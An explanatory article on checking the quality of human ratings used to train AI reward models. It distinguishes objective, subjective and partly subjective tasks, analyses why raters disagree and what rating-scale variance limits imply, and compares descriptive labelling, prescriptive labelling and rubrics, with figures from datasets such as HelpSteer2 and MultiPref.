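# Objective, subjective and partly subjective labelling tasks: quality control for human feedback when many answers are valid

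## Objective, subjective and partly subjective tasks

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a system's outputs, such as a score for a reply, a choice between two replies, or a label that marks a reply as harmful. Developers use these judgements to train and test models. The people who supply them, called raters, mostly work for pay and at a distance from whoever uses the data. Some misread the instructions, some hurry, and a few cheat, so any large project checks its raters' work. The usual checks come from labelling jobs in which each item to be judged, such as a photograph or a reply, had one right answer. Raters who often missed that answer, or often disagreed with the majority, were considered poor.

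Developers now also ask annotators which of two explanations is clearer, or whether a joke goes too far. Careful annotators give different answers to such questions. A check designed for questions with one right answer will flag careful annotators who dissent, along with those who never read the reply. How often it flags the careful ones depends on how many answers the question allows.

### From ratings to a reward model

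Most human feedback consists of scores or comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical five-point scale for scoring a single reply, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Comparisons are more common. The rater sees two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale with a tie in the middle, though developers usually reduce the answer to a simple choice before training. A third form is the harm label, which records whether a conversation is safe and, if not, what is wrong with it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains chatbot conversations with such labels, about 70 sets per conversation in a group of 990 and about 120 per conversation in a group of 350.

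These judgements usually reach the assistant by way of a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, and the developer then trains the assistant to write replies that earn high numbers. In the standard version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their numbers, r(A) and r(B):

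P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If replies A and B have equal numbers, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A's number is higher by 1, the model predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. Training raises the chosen reply's number relative to the other's. Where the data are scores, the model can learn to predict the score, typically by minimising squared error. Both methods give each reply a single number. If half the raters score a reply 1 and half score it 5, the model gives it a number near 3, even though no rater chose that score.

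Lambert notes that the chosen reply in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn something even when both replies are wrong. AI judges now supply part of this feedback. Lambert writes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI feedback current models use.

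Suppose a company wants a reward model for helpfulness. Its raters read replies from an AI assistant and score each from 1 to 5, using Lambert's wording for the scale. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a real project much like this at the chip maker NVIDIA. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored replies for helpfulness on a five-point scale (numbered 0 to 4) and gave separate scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three raters scored each reply, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The dataset contains 21,362 rated replies.

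### Three kinds of question

The division that fits this work best comes from research on crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks. *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* (Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of task. In an objective task, each question has a single correct answer. A subjective task asks for an opinion, such as a favourite colour, so any sincere answer is valid and nobody expects agreement. In a partly subjective task, which falls between the two, the item limits which answers are valid but allows more than one.

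A single piece of feedback can involve all three kinds of task. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and a two-day itinerary there, and the assistant might answer Canberra and suggest a museum and a walk by the lake.

- *Does the reply name the right capital?* This is objective. It does, and a rater who answers no is wrong.
- *Do you like the chatty tone, or would you prefer a plainer one?* This is subjective, and the only bad answer is an insincere one.
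- *How helpful is the reply, from 1 to 5?* This is partly subjective. Had the assistant named Sydney, scores of 4 and 5 would be out, since the scale reserves both for correct replies, but raters could still differ over whether a good itinerary for the wrong city deserves a 1 or a 2. With the right capital and a rather thin plan, 3 and 4 are both defensible and 1 is hard to defend.

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, raters watched a one-minute video of someone using a phone app and scored, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they would be with the phone's performance. A phone that stutters at every tap should not get a 5, but people differ in how much stutter they tolerate. The researchers built a statistical model to compare each rating with the spread (how widely raters' answers vary) expected for that item.

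The kind of task also determines which checks make sense. In objective work, shared guidelines steer raters towards the same answer, so agreement among them is some evidence of quality. In opinion research, as the same paper notes, projects commonly check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, and people may disagree with everyone else as long as they are. The helpfulness project falls between the two, so only some disagreement with other raters should count against a rater.

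### Two other ways to draw the line

In *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018) classify questions by how many of the options are correct. An objective question has exactly one correct option, and a partly subjective question has more than one, but not all. In a purely subjective question, such as which colour of shirt you like, every option is correct. The researchers point out that most quality control assumes that only one option is correct.

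Taken strictly, the count can't classify a yes-or-no question as partly subjective, because "more than one but not all" of two options is impossible. Every two-way comparison would then be either objective or a matter of pure taste. Yet the paper's leading example has two options. It compares a task in which raters decided whether two product descriptions referred to the same item with one in which raters decided whether a picture contained a "fashion related item". Grouping raters by how often their answers matched revealed three distinct clusters in the fashion task and none in the product task. Raters were mostly reliable on both, so the paper conjectures that the clusters reflect different but equally correct ideas of what counts as fashion. To accommodate such cases, it loosens the definition and measures subjectivity as the number of distinct "truths" that groups of raters would be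 expected to perceive. The count also doesn't reflect how far apart the correct options are. A reply that could fairly get a 3 or a 4 and a reply that could fairly get a 1 or a 5 each have two correct options, though only the second would trouble anyone who had to act on the scores.

In an older scheme, the communication researchers Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999) classify content by what the rater has to do. Manifest content can be observed directly, like the number of times a name occurs in a document. Latent pattern content requires interpretation, such as deciding what an ambiguous photograph shows. Written guidelines can define it well, but some reasonable disagreement remains. Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they judge whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference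 Alignment*, use the scheme to decide how to handle disagreement. They treat disagreement about manifest content as noise to remove and disagreement about the two latent kinds as signal to keep, though they caution that tired raters and unclear guidelines add noise to those data too.

This scheme and the three-way division do not always match. Whether a reply gives the right boiling point for an obscure solvent is an objective question, but a rater cannot answer it from the surface of the reply. The scheme is useful as a warning against forcing a task towards the objective end. Kraus and Kroll retell a story from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein about researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and defined their categories so tightly that raters agreed very well. The categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers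 would have recognised.

The three-way division is the most useful of these for checking raters, because it sorts tasks by which answers an honest person could give. The categories form a range, though, and raters can disagree even at the objective end. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) collect cases of disagreement in tasks that most people would call factual, including image labelling, where raters differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They conclude that no clear set of tasks is free of subjectivity or disagreement. Calling a question objective is therefore a claim about how many answers are right, and raters may still disagree on which answer that is.

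### Subjectivity, difficulty, ambiguity and error

Raters can disagree for reasons other than taste, and difficulty is the reason most easily mistaken for it. A difficult question may have one correct answer that many people miss, and Jin and colleagues model this by weighing the rater's expertise against the question's difficulty. Expertise doesn't settle a matter of taste, such as which shirt is nicer. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which untrained people tried to tell text by the language model GPT-3 from text by humans. They did no better than chance. The question had a correct answer for every passage, but a project manager who looked only at the scattered answers would have mistaken it for a matter of opinion.

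*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives the fullest classification of what can go wrong. It identifies five sources of problems, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. The definitions and remedies below come from the paper; the middle column applies them to the helpfulness project.

| Source | What has gone wrong | In the helpfulness project | Proposed remedy |
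|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater scores a long reply after its first paragraph | Retrain, give feedback to or remove raters |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | Nobody has said whether a polite refusal can count as helpful | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the information needed | The user mentions an attached file that raters cannot see | Prepare the data again or drop the item |
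| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs or opinions | One rater wants detail and another wants brevity | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
| Identity | The wrong kind of rater gave the answer | A chatbot fills in a score meant to record a human preference | Remove raters |

The five problems in the table can look the same in a spreadsheet of scores, but a remedy for one does not fix another. For example, retraining raters will not help them see a missing attachment. Research has also described managers of labelling projects who took low agreement as a sign of error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the task was the more likely cause.

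The entries for ambiguity and subjectivity give the same remedy, better instructions, which is plainly right for ambiguity but doubtful for subjectivity. Kraus and Kroll hold that no set of instructions can exhaustively define a subjective concept without separating it from what people mean by it, which was the problem with the television study. A company could get better agreement by telling its raters that brief replies are always more helpful, but it would then be measuring how well they follow its own preference for brevity. Sometimes that is what the company wants, but if it wants to learn what users like, the ratings will no longer show it.

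The other entry is error, which includes both cheating and inattention. Much of the crowdsourcing literature is concerned with workers who game the task, but the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed spoke more often of good-faith mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging a text's mood by its keywords. Ten interviews, all with people in research roles in North America, cannot establish which is more common, but they do show that raters can break the instructions without meaning to.

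### Mixed datasets and mixed replies

Labelling projects rarely involve only one kind of question. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgements from two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The HelpSteer2 data included ratings that its makers had left out of the public release, and in MultiPref four raters compared each pair of replies. Excluding cases where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

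The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause, often assigning several causes to a pair. Length was the most common, at 44% of the disputes in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. In about a fifth of the disputes in each set, the user's request had more than one sensible reading. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described itself as a server and another printed a command prompt. Mistakes or nonsense in a reply contributed to 24% of the disputes in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref. The preference labels therefore reflected a mix of differences in taste, unclear prompts, and factual errors that some raters missed or forgave. Sorting the causes was also partly subjective. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6, where 1 would be perfect.

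Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual preference and little is rater error. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Their categories describe features of the prompts and replies, and none covers raters who clicked at random. Almost any two replies differ in length or layout, so a careless click can look like a preference for one length or layout. The study shows that raters nearly always had reasonable grounds to disagree, but not that they acted on them.

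A single item can also mix objective and subjective parts. For example, a reply might warmly and confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The capital is checkable and the warmth is a matter of taste, but the rater gives one score for both. Raters also don't judge the two parts independently. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports experiments with outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and finds that an assertive tone distorted raters' judgements of errors. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

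In HelpSteer2, the separate scores for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, and Wang and colleagues infer that factual accuracy had become the main thing separating helpful replies from unhelpful ones. This doesn't rule out an effect of tone, because the correctness score records what raters believed to be correct. If a confident tone shifts that belief, it can distort both scores in the same direction. Asking about correctness separately is still worth doing because the question has a right answer, which lets the project catch mistakes, but it doesn't remove the effect of tone from the helpfulness score.

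The wording of a task can hide its mix of objective and subjective items. Kraus and Kroll imagine raters sorting sentences into factual statements and evaluative religious speech. They expect raters to agree readily that a sentence calling Easter a Christian holiday is factual and that one ranking religions by peacefulness is evaluative. They expect disagreement over a sentence that expresses pity for some suffering men and ends in a blessing. Yet they place the peacefulness sentence, not the blessing, at the most subjective end of their scale. An opinionated text can therefore be easy to label, so quality control should focus on the question asked about the text. Xu and Jurgens likewise note that one text may be clear under one task and ambiguous under another.

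### Why an unusual answer says so little

A rater's answer may differ from the others because of honest disagreement, bad faith or carelessness. A rater who honestly disagrees has followed the instructions and reported their own judgement. A rater acting in bad faith answers without doing the task, whether by clicking at random, entering the same score every time or using an AI tool that the project does not allow. A careless rater means to do the task but is tired, skims, or settles for the first answer that seems good enough, a habit that survey researchers call satisficing.

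Reliability can vary within a single rater as well as between raters. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a rater can easily switch between diligent work and boredom, so their model assigns each rater a proportion of unreliable answers instead of classifying the whole person as reliable or unreliable. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, a rate too high to be explained by a few cheats.

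A wrong answer to an objective question is evidence that something failed, but on a partly subjective question that evidence can shrink to almost nothing. Suppose one rater in ten clicks at random on a five-point scale, giving each score a fifth of the time. If a reply is so good that only 2% of honest raters would score it 1, a score of 1 raises the probability that the rater clicked at random from 10% to about 53%. If the reply divides people and 15% of honest raters would score it 1, the same score raises that probability to only about 13%. If 20% of honest raters would score it 1, the probability stays at 10%.

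Collecting more ratings from each rater is of limited help in distinguishing random clicking from unusual taste, because both produce many surprising scores. Someone who dislikes long replies, for example, will honestly rate hundreds of them lower than most raters do. Consistency doesn't prove honesty either, since a rater who enters 4 every time is perfectly consistent.

In practice, projects tend to rely on agreement between raters to judge quality. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and they warn that methods that preserve disagreement will see little use until there are other ways to keep out spam. The HelpSteer2 team clarified its guidelines, removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per reply, and dropped replies on which helpfulness scores still differed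 by more than two points. This filtering removed about half of all ratings. The agreement score for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise must reflect the clearer guidelines, but discarding outlying ratings would have raised the score regardless of why they differed.

Wang and colleagues knew that ratings can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding, so they allowed a two-point gap. A reward model trained on the filtered data led a standard benchmark in June 2024. But that benchmark scores a model on whether it picks the reply already marked as better in each pair, so the scores would not reflect the loss of honest minority views. The agreement score does not show how many of the discarded ratings were careless and how many came from people who had read the reply and thought differently.

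## Why middling items draw widely varying ratings

Raters tend to agree on which replies are excellent or useless and to differ over the replies in between. Nguyen and colleagues assumed this pattern in their model, and a simpler model that assumed the same spread for every item fitted their video ratings badly. Part of the pattern comes from how people judge, and the rest comes from the arithmetic of a five-point scale and would appear even if all raters had the same taste.

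### Criteria, thresholds and judgements made on the spot

Helpfulness combines several qualities, and raters weigh them differently. Suppose a reply deserves a 5 for accuracy and a 1 for clarity. A rater who puts 80% of the weight on accuracy gives it a 4.2, and one who puts 80% on clarity gives it a 1.8. If the reply deserved a 5 on both, the two raters would give it a 5 whatever their weights. They would also agree on a reply that is mediocre in every respect. They disagree on replies of mixed quality, which tend to have middling average ratings.

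Raters may have different qualities in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The paper treats this as a fault in the question, because raters are using the same word to measure different things.

Two raters who see the same quality in a reply can still require different amounts of it before they give a 4. A family of statistical models named after the mathematician Georg Rasch describes this with a separate severity for each rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to ratings of summaries. Without its extra term for the aspect under judgement, the formula is:

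log( P(score c + 1) / P(score c) ) = quality − severity − threshold(c)

A stricter rater has a higher severity, and threshold(c) is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one up. Suppose the four thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a strict rater has severity 1 and a lenient one −1. For a reply of quality 0, the strict rater's average score is 2.5 and the lenient rater's is 3.5. For a reply of quality 5, the averages are about 4.7 and 4.95. The raters' severities haven't changed, but the gap between their averages shrinks from 1 point to about 0.25 because both are close to the maximum score of 5.

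A rater's thresholds may come partly from the workplace. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters said which of two replies was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Answers from raters managed by one company, Scale AI, clustered around "better" for one reply or the other, while those from raters managed by another, Translated, clustered near a tie. The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though Translated's raters also worked on different prompts.

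Comparisons should reduce the trouble with thresholds, since a rater only has to say which item is better. To test this, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both score and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts judging each of three categories. The experts' rankings matched more closely when they compared paintings (0.795) than when they scored them (0.697), on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers attribute the advantage to differences in how experts use the scale. Differences in severity alone cannot explain it, because an expert who marks every painting a point lower still ranks them in the same order. More likely reasons are the many ties that a five-point scale produces and thresholds that shift from one painting to the next.

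People also form some judgements only when asked for them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research which holds that people have a mix of considerations and answer based on whichever come to mind. Nearly all of these considerations favour an excellent reply, but the score for a mixed reply depends on whether the rater thinks first of, say, its missing step or its clear layout. The same person may also answer differently another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

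Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish preferences that raters improvise from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but must give one. A rater who would choose reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. A rater asked to score a routine greeting may have no preference, so greetings could draw widely varying scores even if they are not of mixed quality.

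### The limit set by the scale

Variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean, has an upper limit that depends on the mean. On a scale from 1 to 5 with mean m, it cannot exceed (m − 1)(5 − m). This is because (x − 1)(5 − x) is zero or more for any score x on the scale, so its average over all the raters is also zero or more. That average equals (m − 1)(5 − m) minus the variance.

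When ratings on a 1-to-5 scale average 3, their variance can be as high as 4, which happens if half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. When ratings average 4.8, the variance can be at most 0.76, because a mean that high leaves room for very few low scores. At a mean of 5, the variance must be zero. As *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) notes, the average can match a true quality at either end of the scale only if the variance there is zero.

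*A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) studies ratings of speech, images and video. It starts from a model in which each score is 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. The bias depends only on the item's quality, so all raters follow the same rule, with no differences in taste. The variance still peaks in the middle, at exactly a quarter of the ceiling. One of the paper's 16 datasets follows this curve very closely.

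| Mean score | Smallest possible variance | Variance in the coin model | Largest variance with a single peak | Largest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

A bounded rating scale allows more variance when the mean is near the middle than when it is near either end, so a plot of variance against mean that rises in the middle is weak evidence that people hold more varied opinions about middling replies. Raters can still agree on a middling reply, for example by all giving it a 3.

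### Separating the limit from real disagreement

Comparing replies with the same mean is the cleanest way to check whether the scale explains the spread in ratings. Two replies that both average 3 have the same maximum possible spread, so if one drew mostly 3s and the other mostly 1s and 5s, the scale cannot account for the difference.

For replies with different means, a project can divide the variance by its ceiling. Researchers who study the quality of audio and video do this for a whole experiment with a number called the SOS parameter (SOS stands for standard deviation of opinion scores). It runs from 0, for no spread, to 1, for the maximum, and *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) treats it as a measure of an experiment's precision. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) gives a least-squares formula, which amounts to:

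a = sum of (ceiling × variance) / sum of (ceiling²)

Both sums run over all items. In Pieper and Voran's 16 datasets, *a* lies between 0.145 and 0.255, so typical variance is about a fifth of what the scale allows. The helpfulness project could compute *a* separately for coding questions and personal advice, and compare the two values even if coding replies score higher on average.

Dividing the variance by its ceiling can be misleading for a single reply with a mean near the end of the scale. If 19 raters give a 5 and one gives a 1, the mean is 4.8 and the variance is 0.76, which is 100% of the ceiling. A single careless click would make the raters look as divided as possible. The pooled figure is less sensitive to such errors because its formula gives more weight to replies with high ceilings.

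When the mean score is 3, scores with a single peak cannot have a variance above 2, so a higher variance means that the raters fall into at least two clusters. Pieper and Voran suggest that a value of a above 0.54 shows that such clusters are prominent in a dataset, and that a value below 0.05 is low enough to raise doubts about the data's integrity. They regard multiple clusters as a likely sign of poor experimental design or poor rating. That is reasonable for speech recordings but too strict for an assistant's replies, since raters can honestly give both 1s and 5s to a refusal to answer a borderline question.

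The test also misses milder splits. If half the raters give a 2 and half a 4, the variance is 1, the same as in the coin model. Three ratings per reply show little about the shape of the distribution. A project should also check which variance formula its software uses, because many programs divide by one less than the number of ratings. With three ratings, this raises every limit in the table by half.

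Sorting replies by average score also puts the most divisive ones in the middle, because raters disagree about them. A reply that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 averages 3. A second group of raters would not help if that group split the same way. A project can avoid this circularity by grading items on known features, as Nguyen and colleagues did with phone hardware.

### Comparisons between two replies

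In comparisons, a close pair is the equivalent of a middling item. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if reply A scores d higher than reply B, a rater prefers A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both choose A plus the chance that both choose B. When d is 2.2, p is 0.9 and the raters agree 82% of the time. When d is 0.85, p is 0.7 and agreement falls to 58%. When d is 0, agreement is 50%, which is the minimum if raters cannot answer that the replies are tied.

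Disagreement between raters is less informative when they choose between two options than when they give scores. If a share p of raters choose A, the variance is p(1 − p), which is also the largest variance possible for that p, so dividing the variance by its maximum always gives 1. The agreement rate also cannot distinguish weak preferences from firm ones. Two randomly drawn raters agree 58% of the time whether every rater chooses A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always choose A and the other 30% always choose B.

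Asking raters how strongly they prefer their choice helps to separate near-ties from other disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other. These pairs made up more than a quarter of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and over 60% in HelpSteer2. Near-ties do not readily explain them, although careless answers could explain some.

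Comparisons can also reverse the ranking given by average scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) computes the probability of preferring one reply as the chance that a score drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Suppose everyone scores reply A as 4, while 60% score reply B as 5 and 40% score it as 1. B has the lower average, 3.4, but wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which both replies' scores follow one particular single-peaked curve, so it cannot represent the split in B's scores.

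### Agreement in recent datasets

*GDPval* (2025), *PrivacyAlign* (2026), *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) and Jha's analysis of MultiPref in *Whose Gold?* (2026) report raw agreement between pairs of raters.

| Source | Question | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyAlign* | Which of two responses from an AI agent is preferable? | People who saw the responses but not the agent's earlier steps | 78.1% |
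| *GDPval* | Which piece of professional work is better? | Experts in the relevant occupation | 71% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which of two arguments is more persuasive? | People who passed two attention checks | 56.0% |
| Jha | Which of two chatbot replies is better, with ties allowed? | Two screened experts per pair | 49.9% |

In a two-way choice, two raters would agree 71% of the time if every pair of answers split raters 82 to 18, and 56% of the time if the split were about 67 to 33. Haste probably doesn't explain the disagreement among experts in *GDPval*, who spent over an hour on the average comparison. Jha's figure overstates how much the experts conflicted, because a tie from one and a win from the other count as disagreement. MultiPref also had two crowd workers judge each pair. Among pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the groups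 gave different answers on 23.6% but chose opposite winners on only 9.2%.

Agreement also depends on how a project chooses its pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare only the two best long research reports for each query, reasoning that a model learns little from an obviously weak report. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the same experts would have agreed more often on pairs chosen at random.

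Evidence is mixed on whether raters agree more about clearer cases. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, raters agreed 56–69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear-cut ones. But in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, agreement was 58.4% for pairs with a small gap in quality, 51.5% for a medium gap and 58.3% for a large one. Jha likewise found that experts and crowd workers differed about as often when the two replies came from closely matched models (48.1%) as when one model was much better (51.4%).

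Neither result measures the gap as raters saw it. *STATe-of-Thoughts* used an AI judge's scores, and Jha used each model's overall quality, though a weaker model can write the better reply to a particular prompt. Jha's two percentages also depend on a rule for breaking ties within each group. The results don't refute the Bradley-Terry account, but they are a reason not to use an AI judge's scores or a model's reputation to predict which pairs will divide people.

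Much higher figures usually come from filtered data. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, corrected for chance and weighted to penalise large disagreements most. They credit strict recruitment, checks on raters and the same kind of filtering as in HelpSteer2. Using the same kind of score on unfiltered data, Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. The datasets differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of filtering alone.

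### What the disputed pairs were about

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement, in four classes, from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. The percentages overlap because a pair can have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several sensible readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
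| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The style entries fit the account of conflicting criteria, since a longer reply is more detailed but less concise. Differences in raters' thresholds explain little of the disagreement, because MultiPref's raters compared replies directly, and for HelpSteer2 the researchers subtracted each rater's score for one reply from that rater's score for the other, which cancels any constant severity. Judgements made up on the spot cannot be identified from the text of a reply, so the list cannot show how common they were.

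The two datasets probably differ so much on refusals because they use different prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmlessness, and those give an assistant more reason to refuse.

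## Wording the question and choosing the scale and number of raters

Many of the disputed pairs in MultiPref involved refusals. A company with a settled policy on refusals could have told its raters to apply it, which would probably have removed much of that disagreement, but a company that wanted to know how users feel about refusals would have had to let the raters differ. A project has to choose between these approaches before it writes the question, because the choice determines whether disagreement counts as an error or as a real difference of opinion.

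### A personal view or a written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply the project's written standard whether or not they agree with it.

Descriptive labelling surveys raters' own views, and suits a company that wants to learn what its users like and how much they differ. Prescriptive labelling asks raters to apply a written standard. It suits a company that already knows what it wants and needs a model to do it consistently, such as a social media firm that moderates posts under its own content policy. If raters disagree when applying a standard, either someone has misapplied it or it has a gap, and the project can fix both problems. Disagreement in descriptive labelling may be what the project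 set out to measure, so an agreement score shows at best how subjective the task is, and is a poor measure of how well the raters worked.

Scores are hard to interpret when a project does not say whether it wants raters' own opinions or a single standard. Suppose the form asks "How helpful is this reply?" and a separate guide mentions that brief replies are better. A long, thorough reply gets a 2 from one rater and a 5 from another. The 2 could come from someone who likes long replies but followed the guide, or from someone who dislikes long replies and never opened the guide. The project can't tell from the scores alone whether to rewrite the guide, retrain a rater or record a difference in taste. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets have this problem, with labels that neither properly capture raters' opinions nor follow one standard.

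To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

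Raters who were asked the official-sounding question with only a short definition agreed no more than those who were asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction rely on their own views. The five short descriptions on the helpfulness scale are much closer to a short definition than to detailed guidelines, so the project should expect raters to give their own opinions.

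Both approaches take a lot of resources to do well. A survey needs many raters for each item, and they must resemble the people whose views matter. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. A written standard takes expertise to draft and time to learn (a leaked set of Facebook's moderation guidelines ran to 300 pages). Someone also has to decide whose standard it will be, though outsiders can at least read it and object.

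### What rubrics settle, and what they cost

The written standard for judging AI outputs is now often a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. A rubric narrows the valid answers by replacing one broad judgement with several smaller ones. If a user asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors, "Does the plan include rest breaks?" leaves far less room for taste than "Is this a good plan?"

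That example comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has rubrics for 1,147 pairs of replies. The pairs were chosen to be hard to judge, such as those in which the worse reply is longer or sounds more confident. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no criteria. Two experts drafted each rubric separately, seeing only the user's request so that they could not tailor the criteria to a reply they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and dropped criteria that were subjective or ambiguous.

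Two people then judged 100 of the pairs using these rubrics and picked the reply already marked as better 92% of the time. With rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, they did so 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one case the user had asked for sexualised content about a real person. The experts' rubric required a refusal, while a model-written rubric rewarded the reply that supplied the most detail. The experiment shows how much damage a bad rubric can do, but not how much a good one helps, because nobody judged the pairs without a rubric. The 92% is also partly due to the reviewer removing subjective criteria, since raters are unlikely to disagree about matters of taste that the rubric leaves out.

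Yes-or-no criteria still require judgement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts and several AI judges checked 100 samples against rubrics. When the experts judged a criterion unmet, the AI judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but they also marked as unmet some that the experts had passed. The paper suggests that the AI judges were stricter about partly met criteria. A project can decide in advance how to label such cases, for example by stating whether one rest break on a four-hour walk is enough to meet a criterion about rest breaks.

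Rubrics don't remove most of the remaining disagreement either. *ResearchQA* (2025) tested AI judges on answers to scholarly questions, where human experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The best AI judge fell 12.7 percentage points short of that figure without rubrics and 9.6 points short with them, so rubrics closed about a quarter of the gap.

The form of the rubric can also affect agreement. A holistic rubric lists all the criteria but asks for one overall judgement, while an analytic rubric asks for a separate judgement on each. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared people with AI judges on student essays. Agreement was lower when people used the holistic form and the AI judges used the analytic one than when they swapped. This held in all three sets of results, although in two of them the difference could be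 less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If a company changes its rubric halfway through labelling, a change in agreement may therefore come from the rubric rather than the raters.

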